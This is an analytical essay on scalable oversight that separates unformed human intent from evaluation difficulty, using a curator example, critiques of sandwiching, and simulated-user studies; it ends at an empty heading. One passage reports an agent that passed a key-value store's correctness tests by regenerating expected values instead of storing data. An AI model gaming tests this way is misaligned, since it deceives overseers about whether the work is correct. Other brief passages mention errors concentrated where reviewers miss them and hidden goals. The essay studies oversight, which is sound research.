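# How experiments could tell unformed human intent from evaluation difficulty as the limit on AI oversight

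## What are the two possible limits on human oversight of AI?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem and states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such methods in production. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as a scarcity of human attention, which developers must use well when they train AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the difficulty of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses on scarcity. In its account, a person with enough time could understand any single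 action the AI takes, but the AI takes too many for people to examine them all.

Under both definitions, the supervisor knows what good work would be but cannot tell whether the work in front of her is good. There are reasons to expect this to get worse. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* observes that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that the agents may make some arguments that no human can evaluate.

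A supervisor can also fail because she has not yet worked out what she wants. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a software product's intended users often discover what they want only by using it. Someone may not realize that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists as unaddressed the related problem of how to define a user's true goals when the user's preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete.

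There are two hypotheses about what limits human oversight of AI. Both concern the supervisor's *standard*, which is what she would require of a piece of work, decision by decision. The first hypothesis is that the limit is *evaluation difficulty*, meaning that it is hard to tell whether the work meets a standard that is already settled. The second is that the limit is *unformed intent*, meaning that the supervisor does not yet have a standard on the points that matter.

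### A curator, an agent and 20 decisions

Suppose a museum curator asks an AI agent to plan an exhibition about the harbour. The plan involves 20 decisions, such as the title, the order of the rooms, what the last room shows, which objects to borrow, how the wall texts read, and how bright the lights are. The agent makes all 20 and sends back a long document, which the curator has one afternoon to approve.

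Her standard covers some of these decisions and not others. Not every blank is a problem. She does not care what shade of grey the plinths are, and any reasonable choice will do. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, call a detail of this kind underconstrained. They separate it from an indeterminate one, where the person has no answer yet but is not indifferent either: shown the alternatives, she would accept some and refuse others. Only indeterminate details are cases of unformed intent. (Their categories record what a system's design presupposes about its users, since a paper's description of a system cannot show what its users had in mind.)

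The curator has never considered whether the exhibition's last room should show the closing of the shipyard or the port as it is today. The agent's plan ends with the closing. She reads that page, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the plan. A month after the opening, she watches former shipyard workers leave without a word and realises that she wanted the exhibition to end with the port as it is today. She had no standard on this point when she approved the plan, so the plan could not violate one. This is a failure of *intent formation*, which means coming to have a standard where there was none.

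The wall texts go wrong for another reason. School classes fill the museum on weekdays, and the curator has always held that a twelve-year-old must be able to read every text. Her whole staff knows this, so it does not occur to her to write it down, and the agent writes for adults. This is a failure of *intent articulation*, which means stating a standard one already has. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from software in which an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that files values under names and returns them on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values when they were requested instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep what its clients give it, because that had seemed too obvious.

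The curator does give an instruction about the lighting. She asks for low light in the room with the drawings, meaning a level at which old paper will not fade. The agent thinks she wants atmosphere, so it dims the ceiling lamps and trains a bright spotlight on each drawing. This is a failure of *inference*, because she had a standard and stated it, but the agent misread it. Ram and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about what a user means looks exactly like a right one unless the system asks.

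The remaining failure, in the loans, is one of *evaluation*. The curator requires that no borrowed object have a gap in its ownership record between 1933 and 1945, when many owners in Europe had their property taken by force. She tells the agent this, and it interprets her correctly. The plan lists sixty objects with a clean history for each, but one history rests on an invoice for a different painting of the same ship. A week in the archives would be enough to discover the error, but she has only an afternoon to check all sixty objects, and she signs.

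If the curator could check everything perfectly and without effort, and nothing else changed, she would catch the invoice. She would also catch the wall texts and the spotlights, because the plan breaks standards she already holds, and the agent could fix them in a second round. She would still approve the last room, because she hasn't formed a standard to judge it by. Failures of articulation and inference can take a lot of work to fix when found late, but a supervisor who can judge the result can correct them. That leaves formation and evaluation as the two candidates for the underlying limit.

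Researchers have begun to name the two limits. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "specification gap", where users' instructions leave too much open, from a "verification gap", where users cannot efficiently check the long pieces of work that come back. Their specification gap is broader than unformed intent, because it includes both users who lack the knowledge to identify their constraints and users who just don't have time to spell everything out. Krentsel and colleagues' "requirement gap" is similarly broad. It covers any difference between the written requirements and what people want, so it would include both the last room and the wall texts.

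People can easily mistake a missing standard for difficulty in checking. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) considers people who give a language model only a goal and skip the planning they would have done had they written the text themselves. They start by evaluating the output without a benchmark of their own, and they struggle to say whether the model could do better. The paper distinguishes this from the "gulf of evaluation" in older interface theory, which arises from unclear feedback and which a better display can narrow. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often each problem occurs. But it fits the curator's case, because when she cannot say whether a page is good, she may lack evidence or she may lack a standard. Reading the plan may also change what she wants, which makes the two limits hard to distinguish.

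### What makes a limit the bottleneck

In the strict sense, a bottleneck is the limit whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would improve the outcome most. People often use the word more loosely for whatever takes the most time. *Coz* (2016), which describes a tool for finding the code worth speeding up, warns that removing an apparent bottleneck can leave a program hardly any faster. Its method, causal profiling, therefore predicts how much speeding up each part would speed up the whole program.

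For the same reason, the hours people spend on oversight are a poor guide to which limit is holding them back. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), practitioners commonly find that the time they spend specifying intent, verifying outputs and correcting errors stays proportional to the size of the task even as agents improve. That total combines time spent on both limits. A curator could spend nearly the whole afternoon on the loans and still have gained more from an hour thinking about how the exhibition should end.

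We can illustrate the definition with invented numbers by counting how many of the 20 decisions come out as the curator would require once she has a standard for them. We assume that she states every standard she has and that the agent interprets her correctly, so a decision can fail only because she has not formed a standard or because she cannot evaluate whether the decision meets it. Both can be true of the same decision. For example, the plan might include objects that colonial officials brought home through the port. The curator has not decided which ways of acquiring such an object would rule it out, and even if she had, she could not trace how the officials acquired each one.

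| | Mostly separate failures | Mostly joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Right as things stand | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong only because she has no standard | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong only because she cannot check | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong on both counts | 1 | 6 |
| Right if she had every standard | 14 | 13 |
| Right if she could check everything | 17 | 13 |
| Right with both | 20 | 20 |

In the column of mostly separate failures, evaluation difficulty is the bottleneck, because removing it gains five decisions, while removing unformed intent gains two. In the other column, removing either limit alone gains one decision, but removing both gains eight. Someone who tried one remedy at a time might conclude that neither limit matters much. Both limits can constrain oversight at once, and an experiment that never removes them together will miss this.

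The limit may also vary with the task. Krentsel and colleagues treat mathematics as a rare domain with a near-perfect evaluator, because a proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is correct. Evaluation is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck in mathematics, and the open question is more often which theorem is worth proving. In the exhibition, a light meter can measure the lighting, checking the ownership histories takes weeks of archive work, and no instrument can help evaluate the last room until the curator knows what she wants.

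It is harder to say how these limits will change as AI grows more capable. If AI takes on harder tasks while the range that people can evaluate stays the same, evaluation difficulty will grow. Yet Krentsel and colleagues expect better agents to resolve the common, well-documented discrepancies alone and leave people with the rare and local ones. For example, a storage agent might learn how deletion ordinarily works but not whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Only a person with authority over the system can decide that, and she may well never have thought about it. By this argument, unformed intent will account for a growing share of what goes wrong. Both arguments are forecasts, and both could be right about different kinds of work.

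### Why the diagnosis matters in practice

If the curator's intent is unformed, she needs an *elicitation aid*, which is help in forming or stating what one wants. Asking her a question may not be enough. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a language model for a personal essay, dislikes the neutral draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone", but cannot say what kind when the model asks. The user finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and after several more turns realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. This suggests showing the curator two or three sketched endings for the last room, because if a form asked her for the ending, she would leave the field empty or guess.

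If the trouble had been evaluation, the curator would have needed a *verification aid*, which is help in checking work against a standard. In critique, an AI looks for flaws in the work, which here might be mismatched documents in the ownership histories. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can decide between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) belongs to this line of research, which aims to accurately supervise tasks too complex for people to verify directly. Evidence about what an agent did is another verification aid. In the test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), researchers delete several conditions from the document that describes a software task, and a monitor has to find, in the code, the consequential choices that the document no longer mentions. One such choice, a rule for scoring unanswered questions, can reverse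 a ranking of AI models. A similar monitor could show the curator that the agent had chosen an ending she had said nothing about, but she would still have to decide which ending she wanted.

The wrong aid can mislead the curator as well as waste money. If two AI systems debated whether the last room meets her standard, they would have no standard to refer to, and she might adopt the one held by the more persuasive system. Mock-ups of the gallery would make a painting with a false history look splendid. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes the general point that in product development, a manager or researcher who has identified the mechanism behind a bottleneck can predict whether a new AI capability is likely to relieve it. This claim comes from a conceptual framework, and any errors in the diagnosis carry over to the prediction.

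Tools built for one problem also rely on assumptions about the other. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a system that helps users formulate a task and asks them questions as the agent works, and acknowledges that this help assumes users know their goals. It also found that the difficulty of working out what to ask for returned at every step where the user had to intervene after the task began. If the curator received help only before the agent started, it would come too early for the last room, because she first faces that question when she reads the finished plan.

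## Why can sandwiching and fixed-answer studies not detect unformed intent?

The choice between a verification aid and an elicitation aid depends on whether evaluation difficulty or unformed intent is the bottleneck. Most experiments on scalable oversight are *fixed-answer studies*, in which the researchers settle the correct result before the participant begins. Many use *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts or known answers then score the result. These studies can show that people fail to recognise good work, but not that people had no standard for it, because the researchers have supplied one.

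### Cotra's proposal and the need for a metric

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching as practice for supervising models that are better than nearly all humans at nearly everything, a problem that did not yet fully exist. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Someone with less medical knowledge than the model would struggle to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had.

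Cotra wanted researchers to work on what she calls fuzzy tasks, for which no simple program can produce an adequate training signal. Examples include giving advice and writing stories, but not playing Go, where a computer can determine who won. A task probably did not count as fuzzy if people could easily write down an algorithm for what they wanted, or if a dataset already demonstrated it.

Cotra's definition of fuzziness covers tasks where people have a standard that a simple program can't score, and tasks where they haven't formed a standard yet. Medical advice is the first kind, because no simple program can grade it but doctors and patients mostly agree that it should make the patient better. A story is the second kind if the writer does not yet know how she wants it to end. The experiment Cotra proposed only suits the first kind.

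A sandwiching experiment uses a model that is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, researchers first train a model to write short functions, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. They then try to match its performance using a process that people who cannot code can carry out. Other models might explain technical terms to these people, or the researchers might split the problem among many of them. In another example, the experts are fluent in English and French, and the non-experts speak one of the languages and have a dictionary for the other.

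A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can reproduce a judgment that somebody is already able to make. Suppose a novelist works with a model for an afternoon and discovers that she wants a sad ending. She has not reproduced anyone's judgment, so the experiment cannot count her discovery as a success.

The assumption is older than Cotra's proposal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) with prefiguring sandwiching. Irving and Askell give several reasons why people cannot reliably answer questions about what is better or worse, including bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity to think a problem through. They still hold that a right answer exists, namely the one a person would give if she had help getting past her biases, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium.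 Irving and Askell concede that it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for real people.

Their illustration of debate shows how much depends on the concession. Two AI debaters argue over whether a person should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. When one objects that Bali is far too hot, the other replies that the person prefers too hot to too cold. The reply cites her preference as a fact, but there is no such fact to cite if she has never considered which she minds more.

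A follow-up post turns Cotra's idea into four requirements for choosing a project. Researchers need an evaluation metric, based on experts or another source of ground truth, to tell whether their method worked. The model must be able to outperform its supervisors, simple methods must leave room for improvement, and the researchers need a natural plan for doing better. The post scores a sample project in which people who each see only short snippets of a long document help train a model to answer questions about it. The project gets five out of five for its metric, because someone who reads the whole document can decide whether an answer is correct. Its other scores range from two to four.

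A project on how the harbour exhibition should end would struggle to earn a single point for its metric, because even a better-informed person would have no document to consult about what the curator wants. The requirement is still reasonable, since nobody can tell whether an oversight method works without a metric. It also allows fuzzy tasks, but tasks with long-settled standards meet it more easily, so a researcher with a limited budget will usually pick one.

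### What Bowman and colleagues tested

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out an experiment based on Cotra's proposal, which they described as still untested. The full design, as they describe it, has three parties. The experts have every skill needed to oversee the work but appear only at the end, to judge it. The model has most of the skills but does not reliably use them as people want. The non-experts "understand the task" and are willing to do it properly, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do the work or to oversee it alone.

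The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without help from the experts or from anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts then compare the result with what a model achieves under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts have fallen short, the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. In this description, the phrase "understand the task" presupposes that participants always have a standard for the work, even if they may lack the means to judge it.

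For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for students and professionals, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading one of these stories usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers limited participants to five minutes per question to make them depend on the model.

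In one of the MMLU questions, a man sells some of his farmland to a developer. The deed requires anyone who later subdivides the land to build only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and the participant has to name this kind of restriction. She first asked the model, which called it a restrictive covenant, but that was not among the four options. She cleared the conversation, asked the model to define several of the options, and then asked which of them fitted a limit on plot size. She chose "negative covenant", which was correct. She never had to decide what a good answer would be. Whoever wanted those limits in the deed had to decide what the land should become, but the test did not cover that decision.

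Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different ones without it. The researchers excluded one participant from each group for scoring far higher unaided than the others, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both had also beaten the model's best result, so they did not fit a design in which the model knows more than its supervisor. The reported human results therefore come from four people per task.

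| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best method for the model alone sampled 20 chains of reasoning and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. People working with the model beat this by about ten percentage points on both tasks, and beat their own unaided scores by more. The comparison with experts is less exact, because the MMLU figure is a hypothesised score for a committee of experts and the QuALITY figure comes from people without a time limit. *Confirmation bias* also notes that other research has found the benefit of collaboration between people and AI depends heavily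 on the task.

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to rely on their method for overseeing more capable systems. First, their relaxations confined them to a "controlled, relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions" and kept them from retraining the model on what participants learned. Second, they revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants didn't have to work out for themselves when a method was reliable. They saw little sign that participants learned from these answers. Accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves. Third, participants who chatted with the model could reach only the knowledge it would produce when asked directly. Fourth, excluding the strongest participants made it harder to observe cases in which the model was no help. Fifth, participants were sometimes confidently wrong.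 Among questions on which their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of those from MMLU and 12% of those from QuALITY. Sixth, multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had probably had some training on this kind of task.

Most of these limits concern how well people can judge an answer. The remark about unambiguous questions comes closest to the problem of unformed intent. Such intent might have surfaced in questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was or why someone would not want to live on the planet it described. Participants noted that the model was less useful on these questions, and that it seemed to invent details or rely on very weak hints in the text more often as questions became more open. A reader might well have no settled view of a story's message and might form one by talking it over. But QuALITY has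 one correct option even for these questions, so the study would record an error if she arrived at a thoughtful reading that differed from the key.

Bowman and colleagues checked that their participants lacked the relevant skills, because the design depends on it. They did not check whether anyone lacked a standard for judging answers, and they did not need to, because the answer key covered every question.

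### Why the score carries no information about unformed intent

A small model makes the problem exact. It is an illustration, not a result from any experiment. Let *P* be the share of decisions that end well, meaning that they come out as the supervisor would require once she has a standard for them. Then

P = f·v + (1 − f)·g

where *f* is the share of decisions on which she has a settled standard, *v* is the success rate on those decisions, and *g* is the success rate on the rest. Evaluation difficulty lowers *v*. Unformed intent lowers *f*. The value of *g* need not be zero, because an agent may happen to choose what the supervisor would later have wanted.

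Suppose the curator's next exhibition is on a subject she has thought about less. The plan again involves 20 decisions, but she has a settled standard for only 10 of them, so f = 0.5. Let v = 0.8 and g = 0.2. Eight of the 10 decisions with a settled standard end well, and so do two of the other 10, which makes 10 of the 20 overall.

A verification aid raises *v* from 0.8 to 0.9. An elicitation aid helps her form a standard on five more decisions, which raises *f* from 0.5 to 0.75. The researchers test both aids in the museum and in a fixed-answer study with 20 questions, where *v* also starts at 0.8.

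| Decisions or questions that end well, out of 20 | In the museum | In the fixed-answer study |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 | 16 |
| Verification aid | 11 | 18 |
| Elicitation aid | 13 | 16 |

In the museum, the elicitation aid produces a gain of three decisions, compared with one for the verification aid. The fixed-answer study shows a gain of two for the verification aid and none for the elicitation aid. A museum that chose its software based on the study would therefore buy the verification aid, even though the elicitation aid would help it more.

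This happens because an answer key gives every question a standard from the outset, which sets *f* = 1. The second term of the formula is then zero, so *P* = *v*. An aid that would raise *f* outside the laboratory cannot raise it in the study. The study also makes the verification aid look twice as useful as it is in the museum, because a given improvement in *v* raises *P* by *f* times that amount, and *f* is 1 in the study but 0.5 in the museum.

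A participant has a settled standard even when she has no idea what a negative covenant is. She knows that she should choose the correct legal term, and she lacks only the means to find it. The curator was in the same position with the ownership records, but not with the last room.

An aid designed to help people form goals might still raise the score in a fixed-answer study. If it asked the participant what she was trying to find out before she consulted the model, she might ask better questions and get more answers right. This benefit would be a rise in *v*, and it would not show whether the aid also helps someone who has not yet decided what she wants.

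Statisticians would say that the study does not identify *f*, meaning that its data fit every possible value of *f* equally well. For example, curators at two museums might be equally good at checking work against a standard, but have a standard for 19 out of 20 decisions at one museum and 10 out of 20 at the other. In the same fixed-answer study, both museums would get the same score on average. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of *v* more precise but would not help tell the museums apart.

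The same study also cannot measure *g*, because setting f = 1 gives *g* a weight of zero. This matters because unformed intent does not always make the result worse. In the formula, each decision on which the curator forms a standard improves the expected result by v − g. If an agent guessed what she would later want as reliably as she could check a standard she already had, *g* would equal *v*, and helping her form a standard first would gain nothing. Unformed intent may therefore matter less for some kinds of work as agents get better at guessing, but the study provides no evidence either way.

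The formula simplifies by assuming that the curator can check a standard she formed this morning as well as one she has held for years, and that an aid changes only one quantity at a time. Relaxing these assumptions would change the numbers in the museum column, but a fixed-answer study still could not measure *f*, because the researchers supply the standard for every question.

Sandwiching results may not generalize to every domain that lacks experts. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the hope is that methods which succeed where experts exist will also succeed where none do. That hope is at least reasonable when a domain lacks experts because its questions are too hard for anyone alive, since the non-experts in the study also faced questions too hard for them. But a domain may also lack experts because nobody has yet decided what the work should achieve, and participants in a sandwiching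 study get no practice at deciding that.

### Would expert judges solve the problem?

Researchers could replace the answer key with expert judgment by giving people open-ended work to do with an AI's help and asking experts to evaluate the results. This is closer to what Cotra had in mind than multiple-choice questions are. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends this kind of research, using tasks that a domain expert can easily supervise but a non-expert cannot. The expert's evaluation would serve as the ground truth, and researchers would measure how much each oversight method helps the non-experts.

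When intent is unformed, however, the repair replaces the participant's standard with the expert's. Suppose researchers ask the curator and several colleagues at other museums to plan exhibitions with an AI agent, and a panel of distinguished curators grades the plans. The panel thinks a harbour exhibition should end with the closing of the shipyard. Without an elicitation aid, our curator approves the agent's ending, which is also the panel's favourite, and gets a high mark. With the aid, she looks at two mock-ups, realises she wants to end with the port as it is today, and gets a lower mark. The researchers would count the aid as harmful even though it helped her work out what she wanted, as it was meant to.

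The opposite error is also possible. If the panel preferred the port as it is today, the curator's mark would rise when she used the aid, but it would rise just as much if the aid had merely taught her what distinguished curators tend to like. The panel has a view on every decision it grades, so *f* is again 1, and the only difference is that the standard is now the panel's.

Whether the curator had formed an intent, and whether the result fulfils it, is a different question from whether amateurs can produce work that professionals admire. The latter is also a good research question, and perhaps she ought to defer to the panel if it knows more about exhibitions. Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. That makes sense for the ownership records, which a specialist can read better than the curator can, but much less sense for the last room,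 because the panel's skill gives it no special access to what she would want on reflection.

Adding more experts does not obviously help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* defines fuzzy tasks as those that lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. It criticises current oversight methods for assuming that a single person can give a clear and correct judgment on each part of a task. The same worry applies to a panel. If three curators want the shipyard and two want the port, they may be applying the same standard more or less skilfully, or they may have different standards. A majority vote produces a grade either way, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

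Cotra anticipated the related difficulty of what to do once a model outperforms every available expert. One of her suggestions was to use hindsight as the comparison. Researchers could train one model to predict share prices using feedback from expert analysts with the best available tools, train another on which shares actually rose over a year, and see whether the first performs as well. This works for share prices because the standard for a correct prediction was settled before the year began. The curator formed her standard only when she watched the former shipyard workers leave, so hindsight cannot show how well she had judged the plan when she approved it.

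Zhou and colleagues use a version of sandwiching in which the non-expert has a latent intent that she cannot fully specify. This is a step toward scoring the work against what the participant herself wants. Whether it captures unformed intent depends on where the latent intent comes from. If the researchers wrote it down in advance, it is already formed, and it serves as an answer key that the participant cannot fully state.

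### Where a fixed answer is the right tool

Fixed-answer studies still suit the many tasks in which the people concerned settled on a shared standard long ago, so that *f* is close to 1 outside the laboratory as well. Factual accuracy is the clearest case. The curator, the lenders and the public all agree that an ownership history should be true. Suppose researchers took sixty histories whose gaps specialists had already found, and asked non-specialists to look for those gaps with and without an AI critic. The score would measure what the museum cares about. The same goes for many questions that matter in AI safety, such as whether an agent deleted a file it should have kept or whether a proof contains an error.

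For tasks such as catching forged invoices, a fixed answer key makes it easier to measure whether an AI critic helps. If participants pursued their own goals and standards, as in open-ended work, some of the variation in their scores would come from disagreement about what to look for, which could hide a modest benefit from the critic. When everyone uses the same standard, researchers can attribute the difference between conditions to how well people check. Recent experiments on AI assistance for human raters also benefit from a shared standard.

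It is also fair to judge sandwiching by its proponents' aims. Cotra asked how to get a model to use its full abilities for people who understand less than it does, and Bowman and colleagues asked whether such experiments were feasible with the models of 2022. Neither set out to discover whether people have formed an intent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns about overconfident estimates of whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. That is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer, so expert ground truth is a sensible proxy for the paper's purpose. The paper's other suggested proxy, research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, is also sensible because the answers are known.

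This is a problem when a task mixes the two kinds of decision, as the exhibition does. The museum could use a fixed-answer study to measure how much a tool for checking ownership histories improves the checking. To predict how much the tool would improve the whole exhibition, the museum would also need to study the curator to learn how many of the 20 decisions she has any standard for.

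## Do studies with hidden or changing user intent fill the gap?

In four studies from 2026, the user's intent is hidden at the start of a conversation or changes during it, and researchers measure how well an AI system copes. These studies seem closer to the example of the curator and her last room than a multiple-choice exam does. How close depends on where the user's intent comes from and whether the conversation could have led the user to want something else. All four studies mostly or entirely use simulated users, language models or programs that play the part of a person. In every case, what the simulated user will finally want is fixed before the conversation begins.

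### Intent copied from a document

Zhou and colleagues tested whether someone with no software training can get a model to write a professional requirements document for a website. To score the result, they needed to know what the person wanted, so they started from existing websites. They collected each site's interface components, used a language model to search for public information about the site, and had a model turn this into a requirements document, which they treated as the user's "true intent". A model then invented a vague request that a non-expert might type, such as one for help building a recipe-sharing platform. The main test has 37 such cases.

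In one published case, the user asks for a Spanish-language news website, mainly for readers in Peru. The document behind the request describes an existing Peruvian newspaper's site, which has live video, a fact-checking service that follows international standards, and several kinds of subscription.

Zhou and colleagues' system breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions and works through them one branch at a time, mostly with multiple-choice and ranking questions. After each branch, it summarises the answers and revises the remaining branches. A model then writes the new requirements document, and the score is the share of the original document's requirements that the new one meets.

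DeepSeek-R1, a language model, plays the user and has the whole original document in its instructions. When GPT-5 wrote the new document, the tree of questions scored 0.670, free dialogue scored 0.503, and Codex, a coding agent that worked from the opening request without asking anything, scored 0.481. The tree's advantage was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored 0.618 against 0.597 for an agent that asked nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tree scored 0.554, and free dialogue did worse than no dialogue (0.359 against 0.464).

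These scores measure help with articulation. The simulated user has a complete set of requirements and is told that it can imagine the features but cannot describe them precisely. Good questions can draw out more of those requirements, but they cannot lead the user to want something outside them. The score would fall if a real founder decided halfway through that live video would degrade the newspaper, and said so.

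The human participants worked from the same kind of brief. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who worked with GPT-5 on ten cases and had to follow "the given requirements". The scores rose as this person answered more questions. To check the simulated user, other people answered 272 questions, again with a requirements document that stated what they were supposed to want. These annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's answers matched theirs 67.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues judged the simulator only against answers on which the annotators agreed. Some of the disagreements they set aside were probably due to carelessness, but others may have arisen because the document did not settle the question and each annotator had to make up an answer. If so, the check left out the questions most like the curator's last room.

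Users of the system can also answer "don't care", for matters outside their concern, or "don't know", for matters they do not understand, but they cannot answer "I haven't decided". The curator would need that option if the system asked her how the exhibition should end, since she understands the question and cares about it. The simulated user's instructions rule out her case, because they state that the document contains everything the user cares about and require "don't care" as the answer to anything beyond it. The simulated user also reports its confidence in each answer, which might have revealed hesitation, but the instructions tie confidence to how well the document covers the question.

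One transcript with a human user shows how a missing standard could go unnoticed. The planned website would monitor how fast other websites load. The model asked three questions and told the user to reply "use recommended" if unsure. The user took the recommended option on two of them. Perhaps the user agreed with the recommendations, was indifferent, or had never thought about either point. The model's choice goes into the requirements document regardless, and the score cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

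The missing option could matter for training too. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions and penalised it for each "don't care" it received. The penalty makes sense if "don't care" means the question was a waste of time. But if people who have not made up their minds also answer "don't care", the penalty would train the model to avoid questions that might have helped them.

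*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) has an even more exact source of intent. It tests whether clarifying questions help models write formal specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements. A specification says what inputs a program accepts (its precondition) and what must be true of the output (its postcondition). An elicitation agent reads an informal description of the task and may ask a simulated developer up to three questions in one condition and up to ten in another. The agent then writes a fuller description, which a model translates into Lean. The simulated developer is Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the reference solution and its tests in its instructions. It may explain what the solution requires in ordinary language, but may not quote the solution.

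Asking questions did not reliably help, even with a developer who had every answer. On 189 tasks, models that worked directly from the original descriptions produced correct specifications 59.3% to 63.5% of the time. Asking questions changed these rates by −4.2 to +6.3 percentage points, depending on the models and the number of questions, and none of the eight changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. In one of the two best results, 24 tasks went from wrong to right, but 12 went from right to wrong. The worst results came when Sonnet 4.6 played every role, and the losses were mostly in the postconditions. Allaham and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with models losing the clarified information when they translate it into Lean.

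Testing an elicitation aid can therefore misidentify the bottleneck. The aid may obtain the right information and still not improve the product, because a later step mishandles it. A researcher who saw only that the score hadn't improved might conclude that the user's intent wasn't the problem. Allaham and colleagues say they did not test elicitation from people. Their simulated developer is also never undecided, since the reference solution settles what each program should do.

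### Intent that changes on a schedule

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, study users who change what they ask for. They construct each conversation backward, taking a problem with a known answer from an existing test as the user's final request and then generating earlier requests that could plausibly have led to it. In these earlier turns the user can reveal a detail she had held back, revise a detail, or switch to a related task. She might, for instance, ask for a restaurant in New York, change this to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. Because the conversation always ends with the test problem, the test's answer key can score the AI's last response.

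In the main experiment, each kind of change happens twice, making six changes over up to seven turns. The baseline is the same problem posed in full in a single message.

| Percentage correct, GPT 5.5 | Single message | Six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Web research | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repair | 86.0 | 80.0 |

In mathematics, switching tasks caused most of the drop in performance. GPT 5.5 scored 87.5% with two switches alone and 97.0% with two revisions alone. Some of the largest drops may have a cause other than lost intent. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair, where Tack and colleagues observed that it easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

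They also tried restating the user's full current request at every turn. This raised GPT 5.5 from 65% to 75% on database queries with task switches, but it had scored 80% when it received the whole request at once. Part of the loss therefore remained even when the model had the correct request, perhaps because the earlier conversation interfered with its answers.

The request does change in this study, but nothing the AI does can affect the changes. By default, a program assembles the user's messages from the schedule and adds a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". For web research, a language model rewords the messages to fit the AI's previous reply, while an automatic check keeps their content the same. In one printed example, the user corrects herself to say that a regular hexagon can be divided into eight equilateral triangles (the right number is six), all with the same perimeter.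 This correction comes from the program replacing one number with another, not from anyone thinking about hexagons.

The curator changed her mind because she watched the shipyard workers leave the exhibition. A scripted user never changes her mind because of something she has seen, so the study cannot show whether seeing an output helps a person form a standard. It does provide evidence about how well agents respond once a person has formed one. Suppose the curator has seen several drafts when she announces that the exhibition should end with the port as it is today. The agent might revise the plan correctly, or it might leave wall texts in the earlier rooms that still lead up to the closing of the shipyard. If agents often make incomplete revisions like this, helping people form their intent will improve the final product less than it should.

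### Intent that forms during the conversation

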